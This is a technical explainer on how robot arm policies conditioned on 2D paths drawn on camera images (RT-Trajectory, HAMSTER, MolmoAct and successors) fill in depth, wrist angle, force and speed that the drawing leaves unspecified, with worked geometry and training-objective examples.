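# How robot policies fill in what a drawn path leaves unspecified

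## How a robot follows a drawn path

One way to direct a robot arm is to draw a line on a camera image of the scene. A person or an AI model draws the line, and a trained neural network turns it into arm movements. Because the line is flat and the arm moves in three dimensions, the network has to supply much of the information the line leaves out, including depth.

Suppose a user draws a line from a cup on a table to a shelf above it. The line specifies where in the picture the gripper should travel. It doesn't specify how high the gripper rises on the way, because one spot in a photograph can correspond to a near position or a far one. It also doesn't specify the force of the fingers, the speed of the arm or the angle of the wrist, which matters if the cup is full. The robot needs a value for each of these to move the cup, so something other than the drawing has to supply them.

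The *end-effector* is the working end of a robot arm, nearly always a two-fingered gripper in these systems. Its *pose* has six dimensions, three for position in space and three for orientation. A *drawn path* gives only two numbers per point, the point's image coordinates. An *unspecified dimension* is any property of the motion that can vary while the drawn path stays the same. A system's *completion* is the set of values it gives these dimensions in one execution, and its *default* is the completion it tends to produce when the input doesn't specify another. A completion is *silent* if the user learns of it only by watching the arm move.

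A *planner* draws the path, and a *low-level policy* moves the robot. The planner can be a person with a mouse or a vision-language model (VLM), a large neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. A VLM can draw a path by writing a list of pixel coordinates. The low-level policy is a neural network that takes the current camera images and the drawn path and outputs the next small movement, repeating this until the task ends. One execution from start to finish is called a *rollout*.

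Low-level policies learn from *demonstrations*, recorded examples of a task, usually made by a person operating the robot remotely. A demonstration stores the whole motion, including the heights and wrist angles that a drawn path lacks, and the policy learns to fill in most of the missing values from this data.

### RT-Trajectory: drawing the line after the fact

The current design goes back to RT-Trajectory, a Google DeepMind system that Gu, Kirmani and colleagues described in *Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (2023). Operators had recorded about 73,000 demonstrations of 542 tasks by steering a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm as it handled kitchen items. Nobody had sketched paths for these demonstrations, but each recording contained the gripper's positions. The researchers used these to compute, afterward, the line that a user might have drawn, which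 is why the title refers to "hindsight".

The computation starts from the 3D position of the end-effector's centre at each time step. The researchers use the camera's known position and lens properties to find the pixel each point falls on, assuming that neither the camera nor the robot's base moves during the episode. Joining successive pixels with straight segments on a blank image produces a curve.

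Colour adds some timing information to the curve. The red channel of the image is set to (*t* + 1)/*T* at each point, where *t* is the current time step and *T* is the number of steps in the episode. The shading therefore shows which end of the curve comes first and where the arm moved quickly or slowly relative to the rest of the motion. It does not show how long the motion took, because a five-second episode and a fifty-second one use the same range of shades.

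Green circles mark when the gripper closes on an object, and blue circles mark when it opens to release it. To find these moments, the researchers compare the commanded position of the gripper's fingers with their measured position. If the fingers are more open than commanded, an object is holding them apart.

The curve, the red shading and the circles make up the 2D version of the format. A second version, called 2.5D, also encodes height in the green channel, as (*h* − *h*<sub>min</sub>)/(*h*<sub>max</sub> − *h*<sub>min</sub>), where *h* is the height of the end-effector relative to the robot's base. In one comparison, Gu and colleagues gave both versions the same 2D curve, and the 2.5D policy lifted the object while the 2D policy moved it deeper into the scene. Neither version encodes the orientation of the wrist.

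Once every old demonstration has a sketch attached, training is ordinary imitation. The policy receives images and a sketch and learns to match what the operator did. The network is an adaptation of RT-1, an earlier Google robot policy. It receives the last six camera images, each with the sketch stacked on it as extra channels. The adapted network drops RT-1's language input, so at run time the policy receives only the images and the sketch.

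A user of the finished system draws the curve with a mouse on the robot's current camera image and clicks to place the grasp and release marks. They can also pick pixels and enter a height for each. The software attaches each height to the nearest point on the curve and interpolates the heights between those points. A sketch can also come from a video of a human hand, code that a language model writes, or an image-generating model.

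To get the human drawings for the main tests, the researchers tried different sketches for each scene on a separate copy of the 2.5D policy and saved the first one that worked, or the last one if none did. They call this prompt engineering. It's a reasonable way to compare policies on equal terms, but the people drawing had already seen how such a policy responds, so a newcomer's first sketch could do worse.

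### HAMSTER: a model holds the pen

In *HAMSTER* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model (VLM) draws the path. It takes one colour image and a language instruction, and outputs a list of points (*x*, *y*, gripper open or closed), with *x* and *y* scaled from 0 to 1. The points don't include height or wrist angle.

Off-the-shelf VLMs did this badly, so the researchers fine-tuned one with 13 billion parameters. The training mixture held

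- 770,000 exercises in pointing at objects and places in an image,
- 320,000 paths from a simulator in which a virtual arm performs 81 tabletop tasks,
- 110,000 paths from public recordings of real robots, some of them with a different arm from the one in the tests,
- 660,000 general questions about images, to preserve the model's broader knowledge.

None of this came from the place where the robot would work. Paths from recordings can have more than a hundred points, so the researchers thinned them with an algorithm that keeps only the points that define each path's shape.

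Software then draws the planner's list onto the camera image as a line, with a colour gradient to show order and circles where the gripper opens or closes. This format is close to RT-Trajectory's, but the low-level policy is a different kind of network. Li and colleagues tested two existing designs, RVT-2 and 3D Diffuser Actor, which both work on a point cloud, a set of coloured points in space that comes from a depth camera. The policy therefore has the distance to every visible surface, even though the path contains no distances. The researchers trained these policies on 320 remotely operated episodes, far fewer than RT-Trajectory's 73,000. They computed the training paths from those recordings, so a policy doesn't receive the VLM's less exact paths until it is in use.

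HAMSTER calls its planner, a large model, once or a few times per episode because running a large model for every action is slow. OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion parameters that outputs robot actions directly, has to run in full for each action and manages about six actions per second on a high-end consumer graphics card. HAMSTER's large model runs at the start, and a small policy handles the rest. If the scene changes, the policy may have to work from an outdated path. Li and colleagues also note that a 2D path cannot communicate force or rotation.

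### MolmoAct: a path the user can redraw

MolmoAct, built by Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, uses one network as both planner and policy. The network first writes a string of 100 depth tokens, a compressed estimate of how far away the surfaces in the image are. It then writes the drawn path, which the researchers call a trace, and finally the actions. Each stage depends on the ones before it.

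The trace has one to five points, each a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 255. The first point is the gripper's current position, and any others are where it should be at even intervals until the end of the task. The trace doesn't mark where to grasp or use colour to show height. The depth tokens describe the scene as it is now, so they don't directly specify how high the gripper should be as it moves.

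Lee and colleagues added traces to old demonstrations without using the camera geometry that RT-Trajectory needs. They prompted Molmo, a VLM that is good at pointing, to point to the robot gripper in each frame, then linked the points over time to form the path. This works on any footage in which the gripper is visible, but any errors Molmo makes carry over into the path.

A user who dislikes the model's trace can draw another one on the camera image. In the researchers' example, a clean bowl and a dirty bowl are on a table, and the instruction is "pick up the bowl". The model predicts a trace to one bowl, the user draws a trace to the other, and the arm follows the user's trace. In this mode, the network produces actions directly from the marked image and the instruction, without first generating depth tokens or a trace of its own.

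That ability needed its own training data. The researchers converted three public robot datasets into 10.5 million examples of the full sequence of depth, trace and action, and another 10.5 million with the true trace already drawn on the image, so that the model only has to predict the action. They then trained the model further on 10,689 new recordings of a single arm doing 93 household and tabletop tasks. Adapting the model to a new task takes another 30 to 50 demonstrations.

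### Why designers separate the path from the motion

A network that goes directly from an image and an instruction to arm movements can only learn from data that include arm movements, which are laborious to collect because a person has to operate a robot. Paths are easier to collect because a simulator can produce them automatically, and software can extract them from video of a different robot or a person's hand, without any record of motor commands. A planner can therefore learn what to do from a large and varied dataset, while the low-level policy learns how to move from a small set of demonstrations on the actual robot.

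Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on the same simulated tasks used to train HAMSTER's planner, then fine-tuned it on the real robot as usual. It averaged 0.54 on six basic pick-and-place tasks, against 0.58 without the simulated data. The test was small and the gap could easily be noise, but there is no sign that the extra data helped. They suspect that the simulator's actions and images differed too much from those of the real set-up.

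Wrist angles, grip forces and joint speeds differ much more between a human hand, a simulated arm and a physical robot than the route across the image does. A drawn path transfers between them largely because it leaves out these details, which the low-level policy then has to supply.

### Where the design stands in 2026

Most of the newer systems still use a flat path, but they differ in how often the planner redraws it and what other information comes with it.

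HAMSTER plans only once, which suits short tasks. For longer ones, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Manipulation via Trace-Conditioned VLA Planning*, call the planner repeatedly during the rollout. Each time, the planner takes the current image and a short text record of the completed steps, and outputs the remaining steps and a new 2D path. If the robot fails to grasp a cup, the grasp stays on the list of remaining steps. In one example, the arm picks up a piece of sushi instead of the corn, and the planner adds a step to drop the sushi and a path for doing so. The low-level policy is π0.5, an existing general-purpose robot policy, which the researchers fine-tuned to follow lines drawn on its camera image.

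In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give the policy a path as text instead of a drawn line, in commands such as "move from" one pair of pixel coordinates "to" another. The policy also accepts five other styles of command: whole tasks, subtasks, simple motions such as "move left", points on objects, and mixtures of these. The planner picks whichever style suits the situation. Chen and colleagues criticise MolmoAct because its trace works only alongside a text instruction, so a policy that misidentifies a named object can carry that error into a motion that the user has drawn correctly.

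*GT-VLA* (Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath, 2026) is the most recent of these systems and splits the work further. A commercial VLM with no special training breaks the task into skills and marks one target point for each. A small network draws a path from the gripper towards that point, and a larger one turns the path into six-dimensional motion and gripper commands. Picking up an object and putting it down can produce almost the same path, so the researchers train a separate action module for each skill. Following the path blindly can do harm where depth or contact matters, so they also delete it from some training images to keep the policy able to act from the scene alone. They still attribute around 20% of the system's failures to the ambiguity between 2D and 3D, and want to use 3D paths next.

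Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had already built a planner of that kind in *3D HAMSTER*. It addresses a problem with giving flat paths to a policy that works on point clouds. The points on the image have to be turned into points in space, a step known as *lifting*. Because the path has no depth, each point takes the depth of whatever surface lies beneath it, and the path ends up lying on the table. Their planner receives a depth map along with the colour image and outputs a depth in metres for every point. The software places the resulting 3D points directly in the policy's point cloud, coloured by their order. The policy still decides the wrist angle and force.

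*MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to MolmoAct whose reasoning version goes directly from depth tokens to actions, without predicting a trace in between. The paper argues that earlier reasoning models are too slow for real-time control because they generate hundreds of tokens before each movement. To reduce this delay, the new model regenerates depth tokens only for the parts of the image that have changed. Without a trace, the user has no predicted line to inspect or redraw at that stage.

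The table lists the information each path format carries by itself. Text instructions, camera images and depth sensors can supply more.

| System | Source | The path carries | The path omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-Trajectory, 2D | Gu and colleagues | Image position, relative progress, grasp and release | Height, wrist orientation, force, total duration |
| RT-Trajectory, 2.5D | Gu and colleagues | The same, plus scaled height | Wrist orientation, force, total duration |
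| HAMSTER | Li and colleagues | Image position, order, gripper open or closed | Height, wrist orientation, force, duration |
| MolmoAct | Lee and colleagues | Up to five image positions, in order | Height, grasp and release, wrist orientation, force, duration |
| Steerable Policies (path commands) | Chen and colleagues | Pixel coordinates as text, in order | Height, wrist orientation, force, duration; grasp and release unless words add them |
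| LoHo-Manip | Liu and colleagues | Image positions for the rest of the task, in order | Height, grasp and release, wrist orientation, force, duration |
| 3D HAMSTER | Hwang and colleagues | Image position, depth in metres, order; gripper actions in the planner's training examples | Wrist orientation, force, duration |
| GT-VLA | Zhong and colleagues | Image positions for the current skill, in order | Height, grasp and release, wrist orientation, force, duration |

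## What a path drawn on an image leaves open

Many different motions of a robot arm would trace the same line on the camera image. A drawn path therefore matches a set of motions, and the robot has to perform one of them.

A property of a motion is an *unspecified dimension* of a drawing if two motions with different values of that property would both produce the drawing. Wrist angle is unspecified because the wrist can turn without changing the line, but the gripper's left-right position in the image is specified because changing it would move the line.

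What a drawn path leaves unspecified depends on the drawing format. A plain line in one colour doesn't show which end is the start. RT-Trajectory's format uses shading and circles to specify several of the dimensions that a plain line leaves open.

### A pixel fixes a ray

Depth is the easiest case to work out exactly. In the standard model of a camera, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a pinhole and lands on an image plane. Put the origin at the pinhole and measure *Z* in the direction the camera faces, *X* to the right and *Y* upward. By similar triangles, the point (*X*, *Y*, *Z*) appears at

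*u* = *f X*/*Z*,  *v* = *f Y*/*Z*

where *u* and *v* are distances in pixels from the centre of the image and *f* is the focal length, also in pixels. Doubling *X*, *Y* and *Z* together leaves *u* and *v* unchanged. Solving for the position gives *X* = *uZ*/*f* and *Y* = *vZ*/*f*, which hold for every positive *Z*. So a pixel fixes a straight ray out from the camera, and the gripper could be anywhere along it.

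Suppose the camera is level, its focal length is 600 pixels, and the user draws a point 120 pixels above the centre. Then *Y* = (120/600)*Z* = 0.2*Z*. The point is 16 cm higher than the camera if it is 0.8 m away, 20 cm higher at 1.0 m, and 24 cm higher at 1.2 m.

Those few centimetres can decide whether the task succeeds. In *Towards Spatial Trace with Reasoning in Vision-Language Models for Robotics*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) use the example of a robot that must water a row of flowers with the can hovering 1–5 cm above each one. Suppose the drawn point marks the bottom of the can, and the top of a flower is 1.0 m away and 17 cm up. If the can is also 1.0 m away, it is 3 cm above the flower, as instructed. But the same drawn point also matches a can 1.2 m away, which would be 20 cm behind the flower and 7 cm above its top, or a can 0.8 m away, which would be in front of the flower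 and slightly below its top. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by having their model write each point as (*u*, *v*, *d*), where *d* is the depth. They note that deleting *d* leaves an ordinary flat path.

Each point on a drawn path could lie at any depth, so many different curves in space project to the same line. Robot cameras usually look down at a table, so an object moves up the image both when the arm lifts it and when the arm pushes it farther away. This is why RT-Trajectory's 2D policy pushed an object farther away when the 2.5D policy lifted it. The path in that test came from code written by a language model, which Gu and colleagues had prompted to produce poses in three dimensions. The poses included the intended heights, which were lost when software flattened them into a 2D drawing.

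Adding the height of a point usually recovers its depth, because a slanted ray reaches each height only once. The accuracy depends on the slant. In the example, the ray rises 20 cm per metre, so an error of 1 cm in the height shifts the depth by 5 cm. For a point at the exact centre of a level camera's image, the height is the same at every depth, so it cannot be used to recover the depth.

A second camera can also supply the depth that a path drawn on one image lacks. In *3DWay*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to mark the same sequence of points in images from two cameras. Each mark defines a ray from its camera, and software finds the point in space where the two matching rays meet or nearly meet.

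### Some information was never in the line

A path drawn on an image leaves out depth because the camera image doesn't record the gripper's distance from the camera. It leaves out orientation, force and speed because it records the movement of only a single point, the centre of the end-effector. Turning the gripper around that point, squeezing harder or moving at half the speed would leave the path unchanged in any number of camera views.

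In the system that Huang and colleagues built, the points have known positions in space, so an ordinary motion planner can move the arm through them without a trained policy. The planner still needs a wrist angle, which the researchers set with a fixed rule that the gripper grasps from directly above. This rule was good enough for simple tasks. For tasks that need more dexterity, they consider it a poor fit and give the points to a trained policy instead.

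Sometimes the orientation is known but left out of the sketch. To make a sketch from a video of a person's hand, Gu and colleagues locate two landmarks on the thumb and two on the index finger, then use a depth map to estimate the pose of an equivalent gripper. The sketch doesn't include the hand's angle, so the policy doesn't receive it.

A line also doesn't show how objects respond. *L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which people teach a robot by drawing example motions on a tablet. A user might draw a path from the gripper to a cube and on to a basket. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot that learns only from the path will carry on to the basket even if its fingers miss the cube. The drawing doesn't show what to do if events take a different course. In one RT-Trajectory rollout, the arm failed to open a drawer by its handle, then pulled it open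 by the edge, which the sketch did not show.

### Slips, mistakes and gaps that don't matter

A drawing can also be wrong because the user's hand slipped. With the camera in the example, a slip of 6 pixels shifts a point 1 m from the camera by 1 cm. Drawing more carefully would fix that error but would not provide the missing depth.

Zhong and colleagues treat inexact lines and unclear depth as separate problems when they train GT-VLA. They bend and shift the training paths with smooth noise so that the policy learns to handle lines that are slightly off. They also delete the line from some training images, which is meant to help with both problems.

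Policies can tolerate a fairly imprecise path. The sketches that Gu and colleagues made from hand videos were more squiggly than the ones in training, yet the 2D policy still succeeded in 94% of attempts to pick up an object. But the line also doesn't specify how strictly the arm must follow it, so a user can't mark the stretch where the arm must follow closely, for instance to get past something fragile. Gu and colleagues list this among their system's limitations.

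A mistaken drawing is a different problem from an underspecified one. If the user carefully draws a path to the wrong bowl, every motion that matches the path is wrong, whatever the depth or wrist angle. With an underspecified drawing, some of the matching motions do what the user wanted and others don't. If all of them do, the missing details are harmless.

When a rollout fails, it can be hard to tell whether no motion matching the sketch could have worked, or whether a good motion matched it but the policy chose another. Gu and colleagues tried to get an apple onto a high platform, and found it better to draw a path that rises above the target and then comes down. Either explanation could account for the sketches that failed. Redrawing the path solves the problem in both cases, but the user learns little about the cause.

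Many gaps are harmless. The gripper can pick up a ball from many angles, and the user won't care which. Whether a gap is harmless depends on the task as well as the drawing, because a tilt that is fine with an empty cup will spill a full one. There may also be a range of acceptable positions. If the watering can may be anywhere from 1 to 5 cm above the flower, any height in that range needs no correction.

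A sketch is partly meant to leave things open. Gu and colleagues place it between two other ways of giving a robot a task. A photograph of the finished scene specifies too much, including a background irrelevant to the task. An instruction such as "pick can" specifies little, since many final positions of the can would satisfy it.

Some evidence suggests that the freedom helps. Gu and colleagues also ran a planner that converts the estimated gripper poses directly into joint positions, with no learned policy to adjust them. Using the hand videos, the planner picked up objects in 42% of attempts, while the 2D policy succeeded in 94%. The planner had more information about the intended motion, but it also reproduced every error in the estimated poses. It did better than the policy at opening drawers with paths from language-model code, succeeding in 71% of attempts compared with 60%. Those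 paths were already precise, so the policy probably had less to correct.

### How much does a camera position hide?

Some viewpoints lose more than others, and Mehta and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Take a large sample of positions that the end-effector could occupy, and express them in the camera's coordinates, with *z* as the depth. The information loss for camera *C* is

*I*<sub>loss</sub>(*C*) = Var(*z*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*y*) + Var(*z*))

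where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The loss is the share of the total spread that lies along the camera's line of sight. It is 0 if every position has the same depth, and 1 if the positions differ only in depth.

Turning the camera changes how much of the total variance falls along *z*, but not the total itself. The best viewing direction is therefore the one along which the positions vary least. Principal component analysis finds it by computing three perpendicular axes from the covariance matrix of the positions, with variances *λ*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *λ*<sub>2</sub> ≥ *λ*<sub>3</sub>. Pointing the camera along the third axis gives the lowest possible loss, *λ*<sub>3</sub>/(*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> + *λ*<sub>3</sub>).

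Suppose the variances along the three axes are 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 square metres (standard deviations of about 20, 14 and 10 cm). A camera facing along the first axis loses 0.04/0.07, or 57%, of the total variance. Along the second it loses 29%, and along the third 14%.

For work on a table, the three axes might well be left-right, front-back and up-down, in that order. The formula would then put the camera overhead, which works well for drawing how to push a bowl across the table. But an overhead view doesn't show height, which matters for picking something up, and Gu and colleagues note that a grasp only a few centimetres off will fail. The measure gives a centimetre of height the same weight as a centimetre of sideways movement, even when height matters more to the task. A camera at the front of the table would score twice as badly but might still be better for stacking blocks.

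Mehta and colleagues can restrict the sample to the region where the robot will work. This makes the result more relevant to the job, but the measure still doesn't distinguish errors that cause failure from those that don't.

The formula also uses the spread of depth over the whole sample, although the user's question is about one pixel. If the end-effector only ever moves along the surface of a slanted board, its depth may vary a lot, but each camera ray meets the board once, so a pixel is enough to find the position. The formula would still predict a loss unless the camera faced the board squarely. Mehta and colleagues use relationships like this by training a neural network to convert pixels into positions, and they expect it to lose less than the formula predicts.

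The score covers only position, which makes sense for L2D2 because users enter wrist angles and gripper actions separately. In a system without those controls, a 14% loss would understate how much the drawing leaves unspecified. The L2D2 experiments also don't isolate how much good camera placement helps in practice, because they used the same camera position for all the drawing methods compared.

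### Are drawn paths "unambiguous"?

In *MolmoAct: Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe visual traces as "unambiguous" in contrast to language, which they consider vague about magnitudes, scales and endpoints. They have a good point about that contrast, because a trace can end at a particular pixel, while "move it a bit to the left" could mean many places in the image.

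Their test with the clean and dirty bowls supports this. MolmoAct scored 75% when a new trace redirected it from one bowl to the other, 33 percentage points higher than when the instruction was reworded. Half of the score was for heading towards the correct bowl, and the rest was for grasping and lifting it.

This is close to an ideal case for a drawn path. The bowls are in different parts of the image, so a line can show which one is meant without depth information. The model had also practiced connecting different lines with different motions, because the arm took an alternative route to the bowl in half of the demonstrations the researchers collected for this task. With only 15 trials per model, the size of the advantage is uncertain, but its direction is very likely right.

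The claim fails once depth matters, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper's discussion of limitations. They report that when a user steers MolmoAct with a trace, the arm often follows the line within the image plane but makes unintended or imprecise movements towards or away from the camera. They attribute this to the trace being purely two-dimensional. A trace therefore specifies where the gripper should appear in the image but leaves its distance from the camera open.

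Words can specify some properties more exactly than a drawn path can. "Hover 1–5 cm above each flower" gives a height range that no flat line can express, and "keep the cup upright" constrains the wrist's orientation. MolmoAct receives a text instruction along with the trace, so a user could in principle include such requirements, but the bowl experiment doesn't test whether the model would follow them.

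Lee and colleagues suggest using the model's own depth estimates to turn the trace into a 3D path, but they leave this for future work. How far it could succeed depends on what can be inferred from the depth of the visible scene.

### What the scene rules out

Objects in the scene and the arm's reach rule out some of the positions that projection leaves open. If the camera can see the gripper at a pixel, the gripper must be closer to the camera than any other surface along that pixel's ray. If there were a wall 1.5 m from the camera in the earlier example, the drawn point would have to be less than 30 cm up, the height at which its ray meets the wall. If the arm could reach only from 0.7 to 1.3 m along the ray, the height would have to be between 14 and 26 cm.

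Contact narrows the possible depths much more. To grasp a cup, the gripper has to be at the cup, and a depth camera can measure how far away that is. Mehta and colleagues argue that a depth camera would not help with drawings, because a user drawing in two dimensions still can't show how far into the scene the robot should go. That is right for a point in mid-air but too strong for the two ends of a typical path, where the gripper touches something the camera can see.

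A depth map can give the wrong depth for points between the ends of the path. Huang and colleagues note that points in free space remain undetermined even with a depth map, since the map gives the distance to a surface and the gripper isn't on one. Using a depth map to place the example point in 3D would put it on the wall, 1.5 m away and 30 cm up, beyond the arm's reach. Errors near the edge of an object can be just as large. If the user means to mark the rim of a cup 1.0 m away and misses by a few pixels, the software may read the depth of the wall and put the point half a metre too far back.

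The scene can also narrow the options for details that the line doesn't specify. A two-fingered gripper can hold a wide, flat box only across its narrow side, so the shape of the box limits the wrist angle. Appearance is less helpful for choosing the force, since a full can and an empty one may look the same.

The remaining possible depths may not form a single range. Suppose a box stands between 0.9 and 1.1 m along the ray in the example, and the user's line crosses the box in the image. The gripper could pass in front of the box, at 0.8 m, or behind it, at 1.2 m. Both motions are possible and match the drawing. A policy that averaged the two depths would drive the gripper into the box.

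## How a trained policy chooses what the drawing does not say

Whether a policy goes in front of the box, behind it or into it depends on its training objective and on what the demonstrators did. RT-Trajectory, HAMSTER and MolmoAct all learn by imitation, so most of the missing values come from training rather than explicit code.

### The imitation objective

Li and colleagues train HAMSTER's low-level policy to maximise the average, over the recorded steps of the demonstrations, of

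log *π*(*a* | *s*, *o*, *z*, *p*)

where *a* is the action the demonstrator took, *s* the state of the robot, *o* the observation, *z* the text instruction and *p* the drawn path. *π* is the probability that the network assigns to the action given those inputs. Gu and colleagues use the same kind of objective for RT-Trajectory.

The average is highest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Suppose demonstrators in identical situations took one action 70% of the time and a different action 30% of the time. A network that assigns them 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.7 log 0.7 + 0.3 log 0.3 = −0.61. Assigning 0.5 to each scores −0.69, and assigning 0.9 and 0.1 scores −0.76.

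The formula treats a wrist angle the same way whether the user's input determined it or the network filled it in. It also doesn't reward the network for reporting which values it filled in, which is one reason policies usually don't report them.

Bayes' rule shows what happens to the unspecified dimensions. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, apply it to policies that follow a text instruction *l*:

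*P*(*a* | *o*, *l*) ∝ *P*(*a* | *o*) × *P*(*l* | *a*, *o*)

*P*(*a* | *o*) is the *prior*, the probability of an action in this scene before the instruction is taken into account. *P*(*l* | *a*, *o*) measures how well the instruction fits the action.

The same rule works for a drawn path if *a* stands for a whole motion. Software computes each training path from the recorded motion, so *P*(*p* | *a*, *o*) is 1 for a motion that projects to the path and 0 for any other. The path therefore rules out the motions that don't match it and leaves the relative probabilities of the others alone. For two motions *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> that project to the same line,

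*P*(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *o*, *p*) / *P*(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *o*, *p*) = *P*(*a*<sub>1</sub> | *o*) / *P*(*a*<sub>2</sub> | *o*)

If demonstrators in similar scenes made the low version of a motion twice as often as the high version, a perfectly trained policy gives the low version twice the probability, and the drawing does not affect that ratio.

A path can still affect the height indirectly, because the prior covers whole motions, including any link between route and height. If demonstrators lifted objects high only on the way to a shelf, a line that ends at the shelf will tend to produce a high motion, even though a low motion would match the line equally well.

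### Averaging, taking the commonest, or sampling

Suppose 100 demonstrations match a user's path in nearly the same scene. The gripper clears the table by 5 cm in 70 of them and by 20 cm in the other 30. The height the robot uses depends on the type of policy.

A regression policy outputs one number for each dimension, and training usually minimises the squared error. This amounts to maximising the log probability on the assumption that actions form a bell curve of fixed width around the output. For a height *h*, the average squared error is

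0.7(*h* − 5)² + 0.3(*h* − 20)²

which is smallest at the mean, 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 9.5 cm. The error there is 47.25, compared with 67.5 at 5 cm, so the policy scores best with a height that nobody demonstrated. Over an empty table this would do no harm, but an obstacle between the two heights would cause the same trouble as the box.

Minimising the absolute error instead gives the median, which is 5 cm here. OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA, uses this kind of regression. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, OpenVLA-OFT scored about as well as a version that samples its actions.

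Another design, used by RT-1, divides each action dimension into bins and learns a probability for each bin. If the robot always takes the most probable bin, it clears the table by 5 cm every time, and the 30 high demonstrations do not change that height. But with 49 low demonstrations and 51 high ones, the default jumps to 20 cm, while the squared-error policy only moves to 12.65 cm.

Choosing the most common value of each dimension separately can also produce a combination that nobody demonstrated. Suppose 40 people keep the gripper low and tilted, 30 high and level, and 30 at a middle height and level. The most common height is low and the most common wrist angle is level, but nobody kept the gripper both low and level.

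Diffusion and flow-matching policies randomly sample an action from the distribution they learned in training. A diffusion policy is trained to remove noise that was added to demonstrated actions. To generate a new action, it starts with random noise and removes it in steps. 3D Diffuser Actor, which HAMSTER uses, works this way.

Flow matching, which GT-VLA uses, learns a direction of travel from noise to action. In the version that Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, describe, each training step takes a random starting value *a*<sub>0</sub> and a demonstrated action *a*<sub>1</sub>, and mixes them as

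*a*<sub>τ</sub> = (1 − τ)*a*<sub>0</sub> + τ*a*<sub>1</sub>

with τ between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>0</sub>. At run time, the policy draws a new starting value and follows the predicted direction in small steps until τ reaches 1.

For a single number such as height, we can work out what perfect training would produce. Routes from different starting values can't cross, so the lowest 70% of starting values end at 5 cm and the highest 30% end at 20 cm. The robot therefore clears the table by 5 cm in 70% of runs and by 20 cm in the rest, depending only on the randomly drawn starting value. If an engineer fixes that value at the middle of its range, the same network gives 5 cm every time.

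A policy samples new actions every few movements, but it usually keeps to its earlier choice. This is because once the arm has started to rise, the camera images look more like the demonstrations where the arm went high than those where it stayed low.

Jia and colleagues tested this in a simulated navigation task with 200 demonstrations through four gaps between obstacles. Over 100 rollouts, a flow-matching policy went through the gaps 20, 24, 29 and 24 times. A deterministic policy settled on one route or got stuck near an obstacle. When the researchers added a second training term that penalised distance from the demonstrated action, the flow-matching counts changed to 10, 36, 40 and 4. The outer routes became rare even though the demonstrations were the same, so the default depends on the training method as well as the data.

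### Real scenes rarely repeat

The example assumes that 100 people acted in nearly the same scene. Most robot datasets contain nothing like that, and Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) found in *Much Ado About Noising* that this changes how policies behave. They compared regression and flow-matching policies with identical network designs on 28 benchmarks. Flow matching was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision.

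They also looked for distinct choices in the flow-matching samples. In Push-T, a robot pushes a T-shaped block, and from a symmetrical position it can go round either side. All the sampled motions went to the same side. Replacing each sample with the average of 64 samples reduced success only from 97% to 95%. If the samples had split between the two sides, averaging them should have reduced success far more.

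Pan and colleagues attribute this to the many dimensions of camera images and robot states, which mean that two demonstrations almost never start from the same observation. A network can fit two conflicting demonstrations by linking each to small differences in the scene. In the tabletop example, it might learn to pass 5 cm above the table when the cup is in one place and 20 cm above it when the cup is a centimetre to the left. The height would then vary across scenes but not across repeated runs of one scene, which also limits what sampling can reveal about a policy's uncertainty.

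Jia and colleagues' results are compatible with this, because they deliberately collected conflicting demonstrations. They recorded 100 grasps of a mug by the rim and 100 by the handle, from the same starting positions. The deterministic policy used only one kind of grasp, whereas flow matching could produce both. But on the real robots, flow matching drifted towards one behaviour when demonstrations were scarce or training went on too long. A policy that samples may therefore still have a nearly fixed default.

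With very little data, a policy may replay a demonstration. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, trained a diffusion policy on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. When they put the cup between the training positions, the policy closely reproduced one of the neighbouring motions. It should have blended them if it had learned how the motion should change with the cup's position. Even when the researchers showed it pictures of a cat and a dog, it output a motion from the training set.

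A policy like that would take its missing height from only one of its 100 demonstrations. He and colleagues studied a policy that didn't receive a drawn path, and they expect much larger datasets to produce real generalisation. Their result is more worrying for a policy trained from scratch on a few dozen demonstrations than for RT-Trajectory, which was trained on 73,000.

### Habits and accidents in the data

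Robot operators have their own habits, and a policy trained on their demonstrations learns them. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish variation in the routes people take, which they consider useful, from variation in how fast people move along them, which they consider mostly noise. Removing the variation in speed improved performance by 15%, as much as having 2.5 times the pre-training data. An ordinary drawn line tells the policy which route to take, but not which of the operators' speeds to use.

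The equipment used to record demonstrations also affects the path a policy takes. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) points out that joystick-style controllers make it easy to move in straight lines. A policy trained on demonstrations recorded with one may therefore approach objects in straight lines, even if a person's hand would have followed a curve.

Engineers have a reason to make demonstrations more alike. *Geometric Entropy* (2026) compares datasets with five levels of variety in the shape of the motion, including 100 demonstrations per configuration on a real arm. Policies trained with too little variety couldn't recover when the starting conditions differed from the recordings, while too much variety produced conflicting examples that interfered with learning. With larger datasets, more consistent demonstrations worked better. But if all 100 people in the example had passed 5 cm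 above the table, the data would contain no sign that 20 cm was possible, and every type of policy would confidently produce 5 cm whether or not it suited the user.

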